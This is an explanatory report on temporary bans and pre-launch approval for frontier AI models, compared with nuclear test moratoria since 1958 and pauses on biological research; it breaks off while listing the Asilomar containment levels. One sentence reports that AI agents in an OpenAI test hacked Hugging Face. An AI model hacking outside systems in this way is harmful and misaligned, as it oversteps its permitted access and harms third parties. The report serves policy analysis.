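# Temporary bans and pre-launch approval for frontier AI models

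## What temporary bans and launch controls are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Moratoriums and launch controls are two ways to hold such models back. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to an activity, for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. A launch control is a rule that requires review, notice or approval before a model is released. Someone has to declare a moratorium, usually because of a particular fear, whereas a launch control applies to every model within its scope, even those that nobody is worried about. The two can overlap in practice, since a launch control delays each new model until its review ends, and a moratorium may end only after a review has gone well.

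### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until it meets their specifications. They then combine it with other software, such as filters and a chat window, and deploy it.

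Deployment means making a trained model available to anyone, whether the public, selected partners or the company's own staff (internal deployment). Developers increasingly rely on highly capable models for their own engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access as a spectrum from internal use to models that anyone can download, with access through the developer's own servers somewhere in the middle.

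An authority can intervene at any of these points. It can forbid a training run before it begins, keep a finished model from the company's own researchers, withhold it from partners, block its public launch, or order the developer to withdraw it after release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues for looking at internal deployment, before the public sees a model, because companies use their best systems to speed up the research that produces the next ones. A rule that applies only at public launch does not cover this internal use. At its extreme, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

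Whether a ban on "deployment" stops a company from running the model internally depends on how the ban defines the term. The same paper finds that an unclear line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" lets systems in use inside a company escape obligations entirely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that "deploy" could in most cases be read to cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

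Five measures pass loosely under the name of a pause, and they stop different things.

| Measure | What it stops | What goes on meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deployment ban | Making a trained model available to the users whom the ban names | Training, and internal use unless the ban covers it |
| Training pause | Training runs of a stated kind | Use and sale of existing models |
| Recall | Further use of a model already in service | Work on its successor |
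| Staged release | Nothing outright; access widens step by step, from testers to partners to the public | Use by everyone already admitted |
| Waiting period | One particular next step, until a set date | Testing, and everything outside that step |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a pause on pre-training alone would let much of the progress continue. A waiting period is limited in a different way, because it ends on a set date whatever the tests have found, and its benefit depends on how people use the time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has urged Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to train the next, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

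### Prior approval and notice-and-wait review

Launch controls come in two main forms. Under prior approval, the law forbids a model's release until an authority approves it. Under notice-and-wait review, the developer may release the model after a set period unless the authority objects.

Prior approval and notice-and-wait review lead to different outcomes only when the reviewing agency doesn't respond. Suppose a company files a finished model's test results on 1 March, but the agency has two qualified examiners and forty other filings, and never replies. Under prior approval, the company can't release the model until the agency approves it, however long that takes. Under notice-and-wait review with a 60-day period, the company may release it once 30 April has passed. If the agency had found a fault and replied in March, the company couldn't have released the model under either rule.

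Reviewers may well respond late or not at all if they have few staff and the models come quickly. Under prior approval, the developer must then wait, so an underfunded agency in effect imposes a ban that no legislature voted for. Under notice-and-wait review, the developer can launch without an answer, so the public bears the risk and the same agency provides no control. The two systems also differ in who has to make the argument about safety. A developer who needs approval has every reason to submit a full safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under notice-and-wait review, a developer can file only what the rule requires and leave the examiners to find any problems.

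A statute's label does not always show whether it creates prior approval or notice-and-wait. A notice-and-wait rule works as prior approval if the reviewer can pause the waiting period at will by asking for more documents, and prior approval works as notice-and-wait if the law treats a missed deadline as consent. Some AI proposals are explicit. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, called for licensing "both pre-development and pre-release" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*), which amounts to prior approval at two stages. Amodei's plan is less clear. As La Nación summarised it in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the plan would let government agencies or authorised third parties block models that pose an unacceptable risk, but this leaves open whether Osprey could be released while examiners are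 still reviewing it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it questions and receive answers over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer can therefore withdraw the model by switching off the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to limit access according to capability, lists discontinuing the model among the things a developer can still do after release, along with monitoring usage, revoking access and updating safeguards.

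The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run the model and no one can recall it. Anyone who downloads a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million monthly downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in the model, it could publish a warning and take down its own page, but existing copies would still work. Researchers have developed watermarks and fingerprints that might let them trace an altered copy to its source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges both harder to sustain in open models than in hosted ones, and tracing a copy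 would not stop people from using it.

A promise to shut a model down is therefore useful only for hosted models. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made such a promise in the Paris call for AI safety and security, which BetaKit covered in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But while a hosted model is online, others can train a smaller model on its answers, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model keeps what it learned after the hosted model is shut down.

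How strict a launch control needs to be depends partly on whether a mistaken approval can be reversed. A reviewer who wrongly approves a hosted model can correct the mistake the following week, though harm may occur in the meantime. For an open-weight model, the decision to release is irreversible. If Osprey were open-weight, sixty days of silence would lead to the permanent release of a model that nobody had examined. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that developers should release open weights in tiers, each tied to concrete and testable safety criteria, and should withhold any model they cannot release safely.

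Such a rule has real drawbacks, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently and depend less on a few suppliers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* acknowledges these benefits and therefore restricts open weights only in its top tier. A ban on hosted models may also achieve less if open models are close behind. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. That is one company's figure on one kind of test, and it is over a year old. Still, where the gap is that small, banning only the closed model would not stop people from getting similar capabilities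 from an open one.

### Why the matter is international

Model weights can be copied across borders as easily as any other file, so a country that forbids release cannot keep out a model that a company has published elsewhere. An attacker in one country can also use a model hosted in a second to harm people in a third. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest for this reason.

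The losses from waiting, however, fall on whoever waits. If one of two rival companies holds its model back for three months, everyone gains a little safety, including the rival's customers, but the company that waited loses sales and perhaps its lead. When Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, The Business Times quoted Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Countries are in the same position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

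People who agree about the pressure disagree about how to respond. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and argues for going slower instead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this doesn't go far enough (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Their main disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, a country with a lead can slow down for that long without other countries' agreement, but no lead is long enough for ten years of work.

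An agreement to wait together removes the penalty for waiting only if each party believes the others are waiting too. The parties therefore need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. The checks must be fast enough to catch breakout, in which a party leaves or violates the agreement and resumes the forbidden activity before others can respond.

At the start of 2026, the management of these risks was still largely voluntary. Several events close together then made bans and launch controls a practical question. In June, the United States suspended two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for 18 days. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face. There were also pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower capability progress. In September, 22 political leaders appealed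 for mandatory testing before deployment, but the United States and China were not among the signatories Hindustan Times listed in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). At the start of December, *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay.

### The seven design choices

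Whoever writes a moratorium or a launch control, for warheads or for software, has to settle seven things.

- *Who decides.* A company can bind itself, a regulator can bind the companies within its reach, and a treaty can bind states. A company's pledge is the quickest to make and the easiest to drop.
- *Coverage.* This means both the models and the activities (training, internal use, release). David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, objects that the audits in Amodei's plan are fixed costs which large laboratories can absorb and the makers of small custom models cannot. Safety advocates have long replied that small models carry risks as well, above all those that anyone can download and alter, as Ya Libnan also records.
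- *Trigger.* The trigger is the event or measured threshold that brings a ban or review into force. It is easier to call for one than to fix it: the 22 leaders referred to capability thresholds and named none.
- *Length.* A measure can run for a set number of days or have no date at all.
- *Default on expiry.* Something happens when the time runs out and nobody has acted. A sunset clause ends the measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it; the opposite arrangement keeps it in force until someone lifts it. Osprey's fate under the two kinds of review was a matter of this choice alone.
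- *Exemptions.* Research, defence and safety testing are obvious candidates. Each exemption needs a border, and the trouble over "research" and "deployment" shows how an operational system can end up on the wrong side of it.
- *Exit condition.* This is what someone must show or do before a ban or pause ends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international halt to dangerous advances in AI that would last until development can proceed without the risk of human extinction, war or large-scale misuse. Their halt ends on a finding of fact, so someone has to have the authority to make that finding, and the other parties have to accept it.

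## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to the present

Governments have paused nuclear testing, resumed it and paused it again since 1958. This history provides almost seventy years of evidence on what makes a moratorium last when no higher authority can enforce it. In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in parallel while they negotiated. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, an American law in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. The CTBT has still not come into force.

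| | Pledges of 1958 | Treaty of 1963 | US law of 1992 | CTBT of 1996 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | The member states | Congress | The member states |
| Coverage | All nuclear weapon tests | Tests in the air, in space and under water | American underground tests | Every nuclear explosion |
| Trigger | The opening of talks | Ratification | Passage of the law | Ratification by 44 named states |
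| Length | One year, then two months more (US pledge) | Unlimited | Nine months, then a permanent stop from October 1996 | Unlimited |
| Default on expiry | Freedom to test | No expiry | A limited number of tests after the nine months | No expiry |
| Exemptions | Laboratory research | Underground tests | Up to 15 tests before October 1996 | None |
| Exit condition | A test by the other side | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests | A nuclear test by any foreign state | Withdrawal in a state's supreme interest |

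### What the experts of 1958 thought detectable

Fallout was the first reason for banning nuclear tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. In 1957 the United States fired a small device called RAINIER deep enough under Nevada to trap all its radioactive products. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. A country could now test without fallout, and outsiders could detect such a test only from the waves it sent through the ground.

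On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier and the Americans were about to start one, so President Eisenhower dismissed the offer as a gimmick. He proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what those scientists concluded and where they went wrong.

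The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates found few difficulties with detecting tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder because they had data from only one, RAINIER. They accepted one method of telling an explosion from an earthquake, called "first motion". An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station, while the first wave from an earthquake should lower the ground at some stations. Several stations must each detect that first movement above the background noise, and smaller explosions require a denser network.

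The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion worth detecting. American scientists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based stations, which William Penney, the head of the British delegation, expected to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The remainder, between 20 and 100 a year, would require on-site inspections. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles each time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event to be inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

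### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of formal negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the pause if a control system was in place and other arms control made progress. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected to the time limit and the conditions but accepted the date. All three powers then ran extensive test series in the two months before the talks. Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing a week into the talks, but it then stopped as well.

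The last American tests before the pause, the HARDTACK II series, considerably harmed the negotiations. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that seismic records from the tests indicated that the agreed network's threshold was closer to 20 kilotons than five. Soon afterwards Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation described a way to hide a test, called "decoupling", in which the tester explodes the bomb in a cavity so large that the surrounding rock flexes and springs back without permanent damage. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped to present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Russians seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on that scale. They replied that nobody had shown decoupling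 would work in practice. They also refused to consider the HARDTACK II data, because the Americans had used a different type of seismometer from the one the experts had specified.

The American pledge expired during this argument. The United States had extended it once, to 31 December 1959, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. Two days before that date, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. He said weapon research and laboratory experiments would continue. No American test followed, and the pause lasted another 20 months with the promise of notice as the only American commitment.

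On 13 February 1960 France, which had not joined the pledges, exploded its first nuclear device, with a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons, in Algeria. The Soviets later accused Washington of dragging out the talks so that France could do NATO's weapons research. Even so, the two sides came fairly close to agreement that spring. Both accepted a treaty that would ban underground explosions above seismic magnitude 4.75, but they still disagreed about the number of inspections and about a moratorium on smaller tests. A year later the United States was asking for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets were offering three.

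On 28 August 1961 the American ambassador in Geneva offered to drop the threshold in return for more control posts or more inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its moratorium, citing the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. It then carried out its most extensive test series ever. By mid-October the US Atomic Energy Commission had reported seven atmospheric explosions in the kiloton range alone, and on 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear device ever, with an estimated yield of 58 megatons (equivalent to 58 million tons of TNT). The United States conducted a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until 26 April 1962. The total yield of that American series was about 20 megatons, roughly a third of that of the largest Soviet bomb.

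### Did an unverified pause invite breakout?

Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest against a test ban, told Republican congressmen in January 1963 that accepting the Soviet terms then on offer would amount to accepting an unpoliced moratorium. The comparison was damning because the Soviet Union had ended the previous moratorium in 1961 with a series of tests. A panel under Bethe, who favoured a ban, had examined that series and found sizeable gains: lighter weapons for a given yield, higher yields, and smaller fission triggers (the atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb). The panel also concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. In the same period, the American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, were not even allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation to resume testing.

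The Soviet Union did gain from breaking out of the moratorium, but it is much less clear that the kind of verification negotiators had debated for three years would have stopped it. Seismic stations are meant to detect secret tests, and the Soviet Union announced that its pause was over and then tested in the open air. Outsiders had missed the preparations, which seismometers could not have recorded. The United States seems to have drawn this lesson, because in March 1962 it proposed that heads of state periodically declare that no preparations were under way, and that each side be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites a certain number of times a year.

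The Soviet Union may not have violated anything. The parties had never signed an agreement, the American pledge had expired 20 months earlier, and an American ally had tested in the meantime. The episode supports a narrower claim than Teller's, that when nobody monitors preparations, a pause favours whichever side stays readier to resume. The Americans had made themselves less ready because they wanted to look sincere.

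### Why the 1963 treaty left underground tests out

By early 1963 the two governments were closer on inspections than they had ever been. Kennedy asked for eight to ten a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow two or three. The Soviet government held that the West would use inspections for spying. In Congress, the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney testified that decoupling could weaken a test's seismic signal 200-fold. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate for any treaty, and a comprehensive ban looked unlikely to get those votes even if he and Khrushchev agreed on the number of inspections.

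Tests in the atmosphere raised no such problem, because each side could detect them from outside the other's territory with its own instruments. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban limited to tests in the air, in space and under water, and for the first time did not insist on an underground moratorium alongside it. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. It has five short articles and no provision for verification. Military support in the United States also depended on leaving underground tests out of the ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, set four conditions for backing ratification, the first of which was an extensive underground test programme. Another was that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, because it had been unprepared to do so in 1961.

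France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though both eventually moved their tests underground. China conducted the last atmospheric test by any country in 1980. The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. In the three decades after it was signed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

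Much of the technical case against a wider ban later turned out to be wrong. Romney had told Congress in 1959 that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true figure at approximately zero. In the early 1960s seismologists noticed that underground explosions produce weak surface waves, which travel slowly along the ground. Earthquakes that produced faster waves of the same size mostly had surface waves five to ten times larger. Comparing the two kinds of wave identifies an explosion far more reliably than first motion did, but seismologists discovered this too late to influence the treaty.

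The conversion from seismic magnitude to yield was off as well. American experts used a formula they had fitted to explosions in Nevada, with *m* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons:

*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

American officials believed that the magnitude of 4.75 in the 1960 proposals corresponded to about 19 kilotons. Seismologists later measured the relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons at what became the main Soviet underground test site, in Kazakhstan, as *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. There, a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. The threshold treaty that nearly came about in 1960 would therefore have limited Soviet tests at that site to about an eighth of the yield that the officials thought they were conceding.

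By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963. But better seismology would probably not have produced a comprehensive ban a generation earlier, because the Joint Chiefs wanted underground tests to improve the arsenal, regardless of how well a ban could be monitored.

### Did the pause make the treaty possible?

The years 1958 to 1961 can be read more favourably as groundwork for the 1963 test ban treaty. The argument over HARDTACK led the United States to fund Project VELA, a large programme of seismic research. By 1962, better records had cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, so the United States could ask for fewer inspections. Five years of talks probably also explain why the Moscow negotiators needed only ten days to agree on the treaty.

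Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric and ocean tests in April 1959, while everyone was observing the moratorium, but Khrushchev vehemently rejected it. Most of what had changed by the time of the 1963 treaty happened after the moratorium collapsed. Fallout rose so much in 1962 that several scientists thought milk might need protective measures. American strategy shifted towards attacking Soviet weapons, for which very large warheads were less useful. Then the Cuban missile crisis brought both governments close enough to nuclear war to make them want an agreement. The moratorium contributed seismological work and some familiarity between the delegations, but the Soviet test series of 1961 may well have done more for the treaty by alarming people about fallout in their milk.

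### The American law of 1992

Congress imposed the next American pause, which Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached to an energy and water spending bill. According to *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a vote summary by the environmental lobby group LCV, the Senate version barred tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 over the next three and a quarter years for the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and banned underground tests after 30 September 1996. In the enacted version, now in the U.S. Code, that final ban holds "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date".

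The United States nearly resumed testing after the nine months. In *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*, an insider's account, Graham (2021) recalls that in early 1993 every national security agency wanted to carry out the permitted tests, five a year for three years, and none wanted to extend the moratorium. President Clinton extended it anyway, while Russia and France were observing moratoria of their own, and the United States never carried out any of the 15 tests. Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role* describes the 152-foot tower in Nevada for Icecap, the next planned test, with trailers full of diagnostic equipment still parked around it.

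The claim that a pause prepares the way for a treaty has better support here than in 1963. Negotiators in Geneva finished the CTBT three years after Clinton's extension. In a statement that Exon read into the Congressional Record in 1996, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the moratorium had made "a significant contribution" to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. She was defending her own administration's policy, and the end of the Cold War had made a treaty easier to reach. Still, there were no shocks like those of 1962 between the moratorium and the treaty.

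Several states have tested nuclear weapons since 1996 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea has done so six times. On a plain reading of the clause about foreign tests, the first of these tests lifted the US prohibition. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6121* shows the provision still in force in April 2026, but it no longer seems to prohibit anything. American restraint since 1998 has been a matter of policy, and a president who wanted to test would not need the ban repealed first.

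### The treaty that needs 44 ratifications

The CTBT bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. According to Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), these states had nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, based on data from the International Atomic Energy Agency. By late 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, including 35 of the 44. Tonga joined in July 2026, but this did not bring the treaty closer to taking effect because Tonga is not one of the 44.

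The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs nine ratifications to enter into force. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have only signed it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the United States' failure to ratify.

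The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna has built most of the monitoring network regardless. Of 337 planned facilities, 307 were certified and running in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026). Seismometers record waves in rock, hydroacoustic sensors record sound in the oceans, infrasound sensors record very low-pitched pressure waves in the air, and samplers collect radioactive material. The designers aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world, and the network now detects explosions of about 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six North Korean tests. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the 32 facilities on Russian territory still send data to Vienna, three years after Russia withdrew its ratification.

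Seismic waves cross borders without any government's consent. Monitors of AI computing may not have this advantage. The network cannot reliably detect explosions below 500 tonnes, and Floyd does not expect it ever to detect those close to zero. For these smaller explosions, the treaty provides for consultations, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, on-site inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in late 2026, but real inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

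The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have observed national moratoria on testing since the 1990s. India and Pakistan have done so since 1998, and North Korea announced a moratorium in 2018. Russia says it will not test as long as the United States does not, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. These pledges are formally little stronger than those of 1958, but they have lasted about ten times as long.

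One reason may be that the United States has the most to lose from a new round of testing, and other countries would follow its example. The experts in Losey (2025, *Experts*) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would do the same and gain a chance to catch up. In April 1958, a panel under Bethe had similarly warned Eisenhower that continued testing by both powers would quickly erode the American lead. This gives a country that is ahead good reason not to resume testing, but much less reason to one that is behind, as the Soviet Union was in 1961.

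### Since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary left it unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. That autumn the United States was the only country to vote against a resolution on the CTBT in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee.

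In February 2026 the administration indicated which countries it wanted to match in nuclear testing. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling to hide its activities. He also cited earlier American assessments that Russia had carried out very small tests. China called the charge a pretext for American testing.

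The public evidence is thin. The Vienna network recorded two seismic events, 12 seconds apart, that were far too small for it to identify their cause. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a signal with a mix of waves consistent with an explosion, but it said that an earthquake can look similar when the data come mainly from one good station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no indicators of a test on that date. These findings do not rule out a test. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling in rock cuts the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion of 300 tonnes would look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

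An on-site inspection might once have settled the matter, but the site may have changed in the six years since. Inspections under the CTBT cannot begin until nine more states ratify it, including both the accuser and the accused. The American law of 1992 has the same weakness, because it makes the end of a ban depend on whether a foreign state has tested but names nobody to decide this if that state denies it.

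*U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the US government had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to get better at detecting decoupled nuclear tests. The experiment took place in Nevada and included radioactive tracers so that scientists could check their models and the algorithms they use to recognise a nuclear explosion, according to *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (MK.ru, 2026). Five days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. If those visits included test sites, the two countries could arrange between themselves some of the inspections that the treaty's inspectors cannot yet carry out.

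The moratoria were still holding in late 2026. None of the five recognised nuclear powers had openly tested since the mid-1990s, and the last test was North Korea's in 2017, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. In the same article, Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban treaty organisation's Preparatory Commission, warned of a domino effect if any large nuclear power resumed testing. Russia has said it would answer an American test with its own, and its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov thought it too optimistic to completely rule out a return to testing.

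## Pauses on dangerous biological research

Since 1974, biologists or their funders have paused research four times for fear of creating a dangerous organism. In 1974 scientists agreed to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms), and in 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals. In 2014 and 2025 the US government withheld public money from gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. Unlike the nuclear powers, most biologists depend on a funder, which can stop their work without inspections but can't stop research it doesn't fund.

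| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Funding pause, 2014 | Executive order, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Eleven scientists on a National Academy of Sciences committee | 39 influenza researchers | The White House and the US health department | The US president |
| Lever | Consent | Consent | Public money | Public money |
| Coverage | Two types of experiment | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Seven outcomes, in any infectious agent or toxin |
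| Trigger | Worry about a new technique | A dispute over two unpublished papers | Accidents in federal laboratories | A new administration's concern after COVID-19 |
| Length | No date | 60 days, kept for a year | No date | No date, but a new policy due in 120 days |
| Default on expiry | No expiry | Freedom to resume | No expiry | No expiry |
| Exemptions | None | Study of strains found in nature | Work urgently needed for health or security | Exceptions that agency heads report to the White House |
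| Outside its reach | Anyone who declined | Anyone who declined | Research without federal money | Research without federal money |
| What ended it | A conference that set containment levels | The researchers' own declaration | A review framework | Agency guidance and a review body are to end it |

### The letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from two organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including harmful ones. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974.

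The group published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and also in *Nature* (Time, *Doomsday*). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. For a broader class of work with animal DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully.

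The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

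Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". That is hard to prove because nobody was inspecting laboratories, but the request was easy to follow. Few laboratories could do the work, the people who had developed the technique had signed the letter, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the matter. Berg later disliked the word "moratorium", saying in an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that "we didn't ask for any cessation of the experiments". The letter's wording partly supports him, because the signatories asked colleagues not to *initiate* the experiments.

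### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Time put the number of scientists there at 134, and the National Library of Medicine put it at 150. They had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that participants agreed most of the work should go ahead with suitable barriers in place.

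The scheme matched the strength of containment to the estimated risk, in four levels.

- *Minimal risk* required the ordinary habits of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing laboratory coats and disinfecting promptly.
- *Low risk* added restricted access and safety cabinets for some procedures.
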